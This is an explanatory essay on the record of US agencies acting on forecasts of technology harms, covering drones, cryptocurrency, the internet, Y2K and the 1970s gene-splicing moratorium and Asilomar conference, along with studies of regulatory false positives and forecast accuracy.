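# The track record of government agencies acting on forecasts of technology harms

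## What acting on a forecast of harm involves

Governments mostly regulate a technology after it has hurt someone. Occasionally, an agency acts on a forecast of harm by writing rules or hiring and training people before the harm happens. American agencies have done this in very different ways for gene splicing, genetically modified crops, drones and cryptocurrency, but they mostly chose not to for the internet. These cases provide much of the evidence on whether acting early is worthwhile, and officials now face the same decision about artificial intelligence.

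Drones show how little information an agency may have when it acts on a forecast. In 2011 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, projected that 10,000 small drones would be flying within five years and 25,000 within ten. Five years later, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Fortune*, it expected Americans to buy 2.5 million drones that year and 7 million in 2020. The trade press compared the two forecasts, as in Aviation Week's *FAA Revises UAS Forecast Upward Significantly*. The first was for drones in use and the second for annual sales, but the revision is enormous even allowing for that difference. The FAA was drafting its rules for small drones when it published the first forecast and, according to the business-aviation association NBAA (2016), had still not issued the main rule when it published the second. The 2011 projection also relied on "the expected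 regulatory environment", so the agency was forecasting partly from rules it had not yet written.

A forecast of harm is a statement made in advance about what damage a technology may do, how much and when. Neither number is quite that, because a count of drones must still be combined with estimates of how often a drone will hit an aircraft or a bystander, and how badly.

### From forecast to rule

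Acting on a forecast of harm takes several steps, and the process can fail at any of them. Someone must forecast the harm, and the forecast must reach an agency that could respond. The agency needs legal authority to act. It then builds capacity, writes a rule, or does both, and may revise the rule in later years.

The forecast may be wrong. If an agency regulates a risk that later evidence shows, with high confidence, did not exist, the rule is a regulatory false positive. A regulatory false negative is a real harm that people warned of and governments did not act on. A forecast can also be right about the size of a problem but wrong about its kind, which may lead an agency to hire the wrong experts.

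A correct forecast can go unread or ignored. For its report *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency asked specialists in environmental and workplace hazards to date the early warnings in their field and trace the response. Governments often act only after a visible event. Chemists worked out in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, but the treaty that set a schedule for phasing them out, the Montreal Protocol, dates from 1987, two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists the discovery among a number of such triggers, some of which had little to do with the technology that was restricted. For example, it counts mad cow disease, which came from cattle feed, among the events that turned Europeans against genetically modified food.

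An agency also needs legal authority to act on a forecast, a requirement that is easy to overlook. In December 2015 the FAA gave owners of drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds a week's notice that they would have to register. The law firm Katten's *Model Aircraft Registration Rule Shot Down by DC Circuit* attributes the rule to concern that "hundreds of thousands" of drones would take off over the holidays. But a 2012 statute barred the agency from making any rule about model aircraft flown for fun. *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft* (Tidgren, 2017) describes how a hobbyist sued and the court threw out the rule for hobbyists in May 2017, remarking that "statutory interpretation does not get much simpler". By then some 760,000 hobbyists had registered, according to Kelley Drye's *That Won't Fly*. Congress restored the rule that December in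 a defence bill. To clear up the confusion, the agency extended every earlier registration by three years, and the FAA (2022) reported that about 800,000 came due in December 2020.

Agency capacity means the staff, expertise, legal authority, data and money an agency needs to act. Agencies often lack data because firms hold it. Michael Frank notes in CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* that a federal programme for sharing information about cyberattacks signed up many companies, but few of them contributed anything useful. He contrasts it with aviation, where airlines and manufacturers give incident reports to a non-profit research centre that passes them on anonymously. A rule can also generate data. The FAA based its 2016 drone sales forecast partly on the new registration requirement. But after a decade of registration, its estimates of hobby drones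 in active use in 2025 still range from 0.41 million to 1.93 million, with 1.55 million as the best guess.

The last step is revision, which legislators can inadvertently obstruct. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) describes how Congress tied the clean-up requirements for smog to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for the standard to change, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically.

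The dates of forecast, action and revision in the main American cases are these.

| Case | Forecast | Early action | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | 1974: biologists warn that altered microbes could be dangerous and call for a pause | 1976: National Institutes of Health issues laboratory safety guidelines | Relaxed in steps from 1978; in 2019 special federal review of gene-therapy trials ends |
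| Genetically modified crops | Early 1980s: warnings that engineered plants could become weeds or pests | 1986: federal framework; 1987: Department of Agriculture rule | 2020 rewrite, which a court threw out in 2024 |
| Drones | 2011 and 2016: FAA projections of numbers | December 2015: registration; 2016: rule for commercial flights | 2017: court strikes down hobby registration, Congress restores it; 2024: FAA fully enforces electronic identification |
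| Cryptocurrency | 2012: FBI assessment of criminal uses of bitcoin | 2013: Treasury guidance under existing law; 2015: New York licence | 2025: federal statute on stablecoins |
| Internet | 1995: warnings in Congress about children and online pornography | 1996: ban on indecent material, and immunity for platforms; 1997: White House policy of restraint | 1997: Supreme Court strikes down the ban; 2018: Congress narrows the immunity |

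### Why early action is hard

The standard account of why it is hard to act on a forecast of harm is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), as quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is plain, change is expensive and slow. Collingridge used the example of the car, whose design or use a government could have altered with little trouble in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the air pollution in cities full of cars. By the time everyone knew about the pollution, jobs, roads and suburbs depended on cars.

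Collingridge thought some control was still possible despite his dilemma, and he proposed methods for deciding under ignorance. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they read about these methods. The main one was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which meant keeping several technical options open, avoiding reliance on a few huge installations, and choosing systems that still perform tolerably after a mistake. On this view, a regulator that cannot see far ahead should worry less about improving its forecast and more about the consequences of being wrong.

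The dilemma between knowledge and control is more severe for some technologies than for others. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* separates knowledge (whether we understand the risk and what would reduce it) from control (whether anyone can make the change), and examines forty years of cases to find where strength in one made up for weakness in the other. New technologies often do damage by old mechanisms. For example, known chemistry is enough to predict what a new factory process's sulphur emissions will do. In nuclear power and civil aviation, knowledge of rare disasters was poor, but control was strong because a modest number of competent organisations ran the systems and few people opposed strict safety in principle. The early gene-splicing experiments were similar. Experts disagreed about whether they were dangerous at all, but a pause could hold because public agencies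 paid for much of the work and the researchers knew one another.

Parson finds the greatest difficulty where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people and firms respond to the technology, and where a single name, such as artificial intelligence or genetically modified organisms, covers a shifting set of activities. Bitcoin and the early internet seem to fit the second case, though that is an inference from Parson's categories. Warning about drones is easier because the damage a hard object can do to an aircraft engine is well understood.

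The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. In the introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland gives the example of privacy rules, which lawmakers write around "a snapshot of a technology" that has changed by the time the rules take effect. Marchant adds that legislatures, agencies and courts have themselves slowed down in recent decades, which widens the gap further. The Technology Liberation Front piece treats the Collingridge dilemma as, in a sense, the same problem restated. The two overlap, but they call for different remedies. The car spread over decades and still produced the dilemma because people did not know early on what harms it would cause, so a faster legislature would not have helped. When everybody can see the next step coming but the statute still names last year's product, the remedy is a quicker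 way of amending the rule rather than better forecasting.

### Building capacity and writing rules

An agency that believes a forecast can build capacity or write a rule, and discussions of early regulation tend not to distinguish the two. Building capacity includes hiring engineers, funding tests, setting up reporting, and asking the legislature for powers. A rule tells firms and users what they may do. Guidance falls between the two. It is an agency's published reading of existing law or recommended practice, which the agency can change more easily than a binding regulation.

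The difference between building capacity and making a rule matters most when the forecast is wrong. If an agency hires engineers for a danger that never arrives, it spends money on their salaries but can move them to other work. A rule against the same danger burdens everyone it covers, and firms that have paid to comply may come to like it because it keeps newcomers out. By Collingridge's standard, then, building capacity is usually the easier decision to correct. It also shortens the delay if a rule becomes necessary. Askland rejects keeping the law out until a technology nears the market, arguing that a regulator who starts learning at that point holds up the launch and leaves everyone uncertain in the meantime.

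But capacity alone does not prevent harm, because an expert office with no power to stop a dangerous product can only describe it. Budgets for harms that have not occurred are also hard to defend year after year. This may be why agencies so often issue rules instead, since rules cost the treasury little and show that the agencies acted.

### Precaution and permissionless innovation

The precautionary principle holds that governments may act against a serious potential harm before the science is settled. Britannica's definition, which the Institute for Policy Innovation includes in *Permissionless Innovation vs. the Precautionary Principle*, a paper hostile to the principle, covers only legitimising "preventative measures" against potential risks. In the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir defend roughly this version and object to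 opponents who equate it with smashing machines. The best argument for the principle draws on Parson's point that the benefits of innovation tend to be immediate, concrete and concentrated among particular people, while the harms tend to come late and be spread thinly across everyone. If governments wait for proof, the people who benefit early will usually have won by the time it arrives, and some harms cannot be undone.

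*Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016) is the fullest statement of the opposing view. Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argues that new technologies should be allowed by default and that whoever wants to restrict one in advance should carry the burden of proof. He argues that people learn what a technology is good for, and how to live with its faults, by using it. Policy built around worst cases stops that learning and forgoes benefits that can then never be counted. When problems do appear, Thierer would turn first to education, social norms, self-regulation and ordinary lawsuits. He explicitly accepts precaution in particular cases where a rigorous benefit-cost analysis supports it.

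The two sides disagree less when each is described in its own words. Thierer describes precaution as a demand that developers prove their products will cause no harm, which is much stronger than anything in Britannica's wording. They mainly disagree about who must produce evidence when little exists, and about whether it is worse to act on a false alarm or to miss a real harm. If most early warnings are false alarms, Thierer's default of fixing problems afterwards avoids many needless restrictions, though searches for clear examples of false alarms have turned up few. If late control is as difficult and expensive as Collingridge believed, that default is a poor plan for harms that spread quickly or last.

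### Four tests

The case histories can speak to that quarrel if someone puts the same four tests to each of them.

- Was the forecast right? Did the harm occur, or, where a rule intervened, does later evidence show that it would have?
- Was capacity ready in time, before the technology had spread?
- Did the rule still fit years later, once the products and the knowledge had changed?
- Whom did it serve: the public it was meant to protect, or the firms it was meant to restrain? (The regulated industry's success in steering rules toward its own interest goes by the name of regulatory capture.)

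An agency can forecast accurately but lack the authority to act on the forecast. In 2015, FAA officials correctly predicted that there would soon be hundreds of thousands of new hobby drones, but they lacked the authority to make hobbyists register them.

None of the four is simply a test of whether harm occurred, because there are several possible explanations when an agency restricts a technology and no disaster follows. The rule may have prevented one. There may never have been any danger, in which case the rule imposed burdens without any benefit. Or the danger may have been real and the rule ineffective, and disaster was avoided by luck. Parson raises this last possibility about the gene-splicing experiments, which went ahead under new laboratory precautions without catastrophe. If a technology carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year, thirty years will pass without one about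 74 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent a year, the figure drops to about 4 per cent. Thirty years without a disaster are therefore decent evidence against a large annual risk but almost none against a small one, and small risks of catastrophe provoke the most alarming forecasts.

A low toll can also owe more to the emergency response than to the rule. Parson puts the expected radiation deaths from the 2011 Fukushima reactor accident at roughly zero, but credits the rapid evacuation, which itself killed about fifty frail and elderly people. (AI Impacts cites a model that yields 130 cancer deaths, probably too few to detect.)

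When no disaster follows a rule, investigators need other evidence to tell whether the rule prevented harm, the outcome was luck, or the risk was never real. Near misses help, which is why aviation regulators log so many failures that hurt nobody. Laboratory tests of the feared mechanism and comparisons with a country that did not regulate the technology also help. Without any of this evidence, nobody knows whether the rule worked.

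## How often warnings about technologies have proved right

The disagreement between Thierer and the defenders of precaution depends partly on how many early warnings are false. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) is the main attempt to count them. Hansen and Tickner updated the count in 2013 in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons*. This filled a gap in the 2001 volume, which dealt only with warnings that governments had missed. The editors had invited industry representatives to send in examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones.

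### The search for false alarms

Their definition of a regulatory false positive requires both a government measure and later "high confidence" that the risk was absent, a term the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines as 67 to 95 per cent. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels count as measures, but deciding to study the risk further or putting a chemical on a list of substances of concern does not.

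The researchers first searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive, most of them from a few books, several of which were by critics of health regulation. They then checked each case against current science, starting with international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national bodies, then journal articles, and looked up what governments had done. The 88 cases break down as follows.

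| Category | What puts a case there | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | Uncertain or disputed evidence | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Unregulated alarm | A warning, but no government measure | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics dismissed one risk and left out others | 7 | Nuclear power |
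| Risk-risk trade-off | Acting against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | Both parts of the definition hold | 4 | Saccharin |

The best documented of the four false positives is the American swine flu campaign of 1976. That January a new flu strain made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic and fitted popular theories about flu. One theory held that major epidemics came about every eleven years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968. By that theory, another was due in the late 1970s. The director of the federal Center for Disease Control recommended vaccinating everybody. One member of the centre's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. President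 Ford asked Congress for $135 million, saying he "would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it".

Evidence against the forecast came quickly. British researchers gave the swine flu virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. The campaign went ahead and reached about 40 million people before doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. About one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people developed it, compared with fewer than one in a million others. The centre suspended the campaign in December, and swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter. The federal government spent over $100 million on the campaign and another $83 million compensating people who sued. It also gained a national disease surveillance system.

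Saccharin, a sweetener, gave rats bladder cancer, and from 1977 American products containing it had to carry a warning. Researchers later found that the mechanism does not seem to operate in humans. Food irradiation kills bacteria and insects. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. It approved no new uses of irradiation until the 1980s, by which time a World Health Organization review had found the process safe for consumers. Hansen and Tickner apply this finding only to consumers, because they found no similar evidence about workers' safety.

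The fourth case is southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. The Department of Agriculture expected it to ruin much of the 1971 harvest and had farmers plant extra corn. The blight returned but did much less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed.

The flu campaign and the corn planting did not restrict a technology, so only saccharin and irradiation resemble the cases that worry Thierer. In both, regulators had animal evidence and could hardly have known that it was misleading. Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can catch over-regulation quickly. That was true of the flu vaccine, but Congress did not repeal the saccharin warning until 2000.

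### What four in 88 means

Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged false positives and found that four, or 4.5 per cent, met their definition. They conclude that the fear of false positives is "misplaced". The 4.5 per cent is not the rate at which precautionary rules turn out to be needless, because the researchers did not draw a sample of such rules.

The study's counts allow a better estimate of how often regulation was a false positive. The 11 unregulated alarms cannot be regulatory false positives because no government acted on them, and the 32 unsettled cases cannot be because the definition requires settled science. Of the remaining 45 cases, four, or 9 per cent, were false positives. In 13 of the 45, the dispute was about side effects or a second risk that the critics had ignored. Excluding those leaves 32 cases in which the risk was either real or absent, and the four false positives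 make up one in eight of them.

Even one in eight may understate the share of rules that were false positives. The researchers classed a risk as real if there was a hazard and exposure to it, whether or not a government had acted, so some of the 28 real risks may never have been regulated. If governments had acted on only half of them, the share would be four in 18, or 22 per cent. The 32 unsettled cases could change the share more. Had governments regulated all of these as well as all 28 real risks, false positives would make up 6 per cent of the rules if every unsettled risk proved genuine, and 56 per cent if none did.

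The sample is also skewed in two directions. Critics pick the most embarrassing examples, which should make false positives more common among the 88 than among precautionary rules in general. But critics overlook needless rules that have been forgotten, and a ban can stop the research that would show a product is safe. Hansen and Tickner remark that people often call saccharin and food irradiation some of the most tested hazards ever. Few substances are studied that much. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A rule against a harmless but little-studied product would have been counted among the 32 unsettled cases.

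The definition also leaves out rules that cost far too much for a small risk, although complaints about over-regulation are often about such rules. Acid rain is an example. Two of the critics' books held that it posed little or no threat to American forests, lakes or health. A federal research programme found in 1996 that most forest ecosystems were not then known to be suffering from it, but that some sensitive ones were, especially high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the east. Hansen and Tickner therefore correctly list acid rain as a real risk, but that does not show whether the controls were worth their cost. They are also inconsistent about size, because they count the corn blight as a false alarm although the disease was real and only the forecast of its scale was wrong.

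In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the statistician Louis Anthony Cox welcomed the attempt to measure how often precautions prove unnecessary but argued that the researchers had labelled highly uncertain risks "real" on weak grounds. In his account, they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. They also took the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared dangers of dioxin were real. By these criteria, a researcher could class even a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why so few false positives turned up.

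Hansen and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and say they have tried to describe their method openly enough for others to repeat it. They still conclude that genuine false positives are rare in the literature. Cox has a point about some entries, though, such as the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which is listed as a real risk although the FDA classes it as generally recognised as safe. Reclassifying a few such cases would change the figures a good deal, because there are so few false positives. If four of the 28 real risks were counted as false positives instead, the share of false positives among settled cases would double to a quarter.

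The count is also hard to use as an argument for more precaution. Hansen and Tickner offer several explanations for why false positives are rare. One is that some industries deliberately manufacture doubt, so many accusations of over-regulation are empty. Another is that agencies already work hard to avoid needless rules, because courts review their decisions and firms challenge them. But if the second explanation is right, the low rate comes from agencies that act late and on strong evidence. Agencies that acted earlier, on weaker warnings, would presumably make more mistakes.

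### Which warnings proved true

A sample of warnings, whether or not anybody acted on them, is a better guide to what such agencies would face. The sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 health warnings about technology that caused public controversy in the United States between 1948 and 1971. An earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had compiled the list in the 1970s, so Mazur could not hand-pick cases to suit his argument. According to a review of Mazur's book, *True Warnings and False Alarms*, in the magazine of Resources for the Future, the research institute whose press published it, 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not. The share of false alarms was therefore 42 per cent, several times what Hansen and Tickner's figures suggest for rules.

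Mazur asked whether anyone could have told the true warnings from the false ones at the time. The best indicator was the source of the news. Warnings that reached the press through ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings that appeared on their own were also true more often than those that appeared amid other health scares. The amount and tone of the coverage did not help distinguish true warnings from false ones, and warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were as likely to be true as any other.

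Mazur's rules describe tendencies in a small sample, and they fail for one of its most famous warnings, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which turned the public against the pesticide DDT. An official applying the rules in 1962 would have trusted her warning less for two reasons. Carson was a writer with scientific training who did not work at a research institution, and her warning was not isolated, because her readers remembered both the false alarm over weedkiller on cranberries and the true one over the drug thalidomide.

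Researchers working from much the same history can still disagree decades later about which warnings were true. Hansen and Tickner attribute seven of the alleged false positives on their list to Mazur's book, and after checking them they accepted none as a false positive. They class mercury in fish and monosodium glutamate as real risks and the cranberry scare as unsettled. For laundry detergents and the spray Chemical Mace, they found that no government had acted, which does not count against Mazur's verdict on the warnings. Hansen and Tickner also call the evidence on mobile phones and brain tumours unsettled, while Geoffrey Kabat treats the fear as largely unfounded, according to Times Higher Education's review of his book *Getting Risk Right*.

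### Forecasts of the technology itself

An agency that believes a warning also needs to know when the technology will arrive and how widely people will use it. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested which of nine features of past forecasts were associated with accuracy. The research grew out of a Pentagon project described in New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The project's larger round began with 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. Analysts found 2,092 specific enough to assess and could check 1,055 against later evidence.

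Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would pass if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did, even though the rule gives longer forecasts more years of leeway.

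Only the forecasting method and the time horizon were statistically significant predictors of accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion, but expert forecasts had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and that trend data are best for predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Forecasts in government documents were vaguer than others but succeeded about as often.

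*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), by two officials of the US Army Research Laboratory, evaluated 81 forecasts about the military technology of 2020. The forecasts came from works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored them for accuracy from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles.

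The two studies asked different questions, which probably accounts for most of the gap. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if a tested prototype existed, if anyone sold it, or if some country used it experimentally. They treated forecasts that something was possible if research went well as flat predictions, and they did not count technologies that nobody had predicted. This is a fair way to judge whether a research director picked promising fields, but a working prototype in one country does little harm. A regulator needs to know when thousands of people will have the technology, which is closer to the question of timing, on which long-range forecasts did badly. The FAA got this wrong in its estimates of drone numbers.

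Older studies also found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than others. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought "very likely" by 2000. A panel rated the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002). It judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those on computers and communications right. Albright attributes the difference to trends of falling cost and rising performance that were already visible in 1967. The list as a whole was badly overconfident. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) estimates that about 45 per cent of the forecasts came true, when "very likely" implied something like 90 to 95 per cent.

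Luke Muehlhauser studied attempts to check old long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to trust such forecasts. He also commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which set out to check at least 400 of them. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), he reports that it is hard to learn much of value from any of this work. Many forecasts are too vague to judge, such as the 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and forecasters seldom state how confident they are.

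Hit rates also usually have no baseline, and a forecaster can always score well by predicting the obvious. Muehlhauser finds even the random-guess comparisons of Fye and Mullins unconvincing. So an official cannot judge how much skill the forecasters had from either the 14 per cent or the 76 per cent figure.

Probability forecasts on fixed questions avoid several of these faults. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined experts' judgements of political risk over 5, 10 and 25 years, made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. The nuclear result is somewhat encouraging for agencies, since the spread of nuclear weapons is a slow and dangerous process that depends on technology, but the border result shows that expertise may not help with every long-range question.

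### Forecasts of what a rule will cost

Agencies also forecast what their own rules will cost, and firms that oppose early action usually base their case on that cost. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, compared agencies' forecasts with the findings of later studies for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

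The total costs of rules from the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration came in below forecast largely because the rules achieved less than the agencies expected. Some firms did not comply, and the agencies had misjudged how much pollution there was to remove. Benefits may therefore have fallen short too. For ordinary rules, the cost of each unit of pollution removed, or of each workplace made safe, was as likely to be above the forecast as below it. The agencies consistently overestimated unit costs only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, and unexpected innovation seems to have been a large part of the reason.

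### The Year 2000 problem

Everyone knew the date of the Year 2000 problem in advance, which removed the hardest part of technology forecasting. To save space, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Nobody knew how many systems would fail, or with what consequences. Peter de Jager, a computer consultant, warned the industry in "Doomsday 2000", a 1993 article in *Computerworld*. By 1998 the economist Ed Yardeni put the chance of a severe global recession at 70 per cent.

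American agencies responded to the Year 2000 computer problem mainly by building capacity and setting deadlines. In February 1997 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, added the problem to its list of high-risk areas. A year later President Clinton set up a council under John Koskinen, a former budget official, to coordinate the work. The White House budget office told agencies to repair their essential systems by 31 March 1999, which left nine months to fix any remaining faults. About 92 per cent of the systems met that deadline, and nearly all the rest were ready by December.

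Congress mostly left private firms to fix the Year 2000 bug in their own computers. It passed a law in 1998 that gave them some legal protection when they shared information about their readiness, and another in 1999 that limited lawsuits over the bug. The federal government spent more than $8 billion on its own systems. The Commerce Department estimated total American spending, public and private, at about $100 billion.

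The millennium bug caused very little disruption on 1 January 2000. A Pentagon system that processed spy satellite data broke down for several hours because of a faulty repair. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. There was no recession that year. Sceptics soon pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent far less on preparing than the United States and had also avoided serious trouble. The State Department had been worried enough about Russia to let embassy staff leave beforehand.

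Countries that started Y2K repairs late did not suffer the failures of power grids and banks that the worst forecasts predicted, which is good evidence against those forecasts. The economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), drew the same conclusion from small firms and schools that had done little, and argued that for many systems, waiting and repairing whatever broke would have been cheaper.

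The lack of serious failures in countries that spent little on the year 2000 bug is weak evidence that the United States could have done nothing. Those countries still ran software from Microsoft, IBM and other suppliers that had already corrected the fault. They also relied less on the kind of old custom-written programs that American banks and agencies had been running since the 1960s. And because they started late, they could skip precautions that others had found unnecessary, notably checking ordinary machinery for faulty chips. No country was both as computerised as the United States and without access to repairs made elsewhere, so a fair comparison is not possible. The best evidence that the fault was real comes from tests in which organisations set their computers' clocks forward and watched programs fail.

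Hansen and Tickner's scheme would rightly class the Year 2000 problem as a real risk, but that would not settle whether $100 billion was a sensible amount to spend on it. On the four tests, the forecast was right about the date and the mechanism, but its more alarming versions probably greatly overestimated the damage. Federal capacity was ready in time, largely because no lobby could postpone the deadline. The rules had no chance to go out of date, since the work ended with the event and Koskinen's council closed within months. The public got computers that worked, and consultants who sold repairs profited greatly from the alarm they had helped raise.

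## Provisional safety rules for gene splicing, 1974 to 2019

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. They usually put the joined DNA into a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes every time it divides. In the early 1970s, some of the biologists developing the technique feared that it would produce dangerous microbes, such as a gut bacterium that caused cancer or made a toxin, and that these would infect laboratory workers and then everyone else. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had no statutory power to regulate, but it wrote safety rules based entirely on that forecast, before anyone had fallen ill.

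### The moratorium of 1974

The alarm over gene splicing began with a single experiment at Stanford University, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson became director of the NIH in July 1975 and led the agency's handling of the issue for six years, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He then planned to put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz mentioned the plan at a summer workshop, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and put off the *E. coli* step. Several million people had already received early polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, with no visible change in their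 cancer rates.

Splicing soon became much easier, after Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer used an enzyme that cuts DNA at a particular sequence and leaves "sticky" ends, which join to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. When Boyer described the work at a conference in the summer of 1973, the scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy put Berg in charge. He and six colleagues met for one day in April 1974, and in July they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until the hazards had been better evaluated. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another) or to DNA from other viruses.

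The letter contained no probabilities. It asked the NIH to appoint a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines, and the agency established its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee on 7 October 1974. Scientists everywhere seem to have observed the moratorium, according to Katja Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI.

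### The Asilomar conference

Berg's letter had also called for an international meeting, which took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the roughly 150 participants, most of whom were molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

Three working groups drafted recommendations. The plasmid group arrived with a long scheme for classifying experiments by hazard. The virus group had misunderstood the timetable and wrote its report the night before the conference opened. All but one of its members thought existing federal rules for moderately risky tumour viruses would suffice for most experiments. The dissenter, Andrew Lewis, who studied hybrids of SV40, wanted some of the work to wait until researchers had DNA carriers that could not survive outside a laboratory.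 Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, argued for the same safeguard in a session that afternoon, and a day later the whole virus group endorsed it.

Hardly any of the participants knew much about epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked for a show of hands from members of the plasmid group who had handled microbes that could cause one, and the members rather sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Anderson and another British scientist presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that nearly everyone used, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The plasmid group's report included calculations on the same point, but according to Fredrickson, the debate moved too fast for the participants to absorb them.

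On the last evening a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability, and one of them suggested that the Secretary of Labor might get the final say over laboratories. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. Overnight the organisers wrote a statement saying that most work could resume with safeguards but some should not. The conference approved it the next day with four or five votes against. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. The NIH's advisory committee held its first meeting immediately afterwards and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

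### Turning guesses into containment levels

The Asilomar report recommended matching safety standards to what the Congressional Research Service (1982) called each experiment's "perceived hypothetical risk". The advisory committee spent the rest of 1975 turning this into a detailed code. Most people who wrote in about its July draft complained that it was too lax. In December the members compared three drafts and voted on them line by line, which Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, calls "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". He held a public hearing in February 1976 and issued the NIH Guidelines on 23 June.

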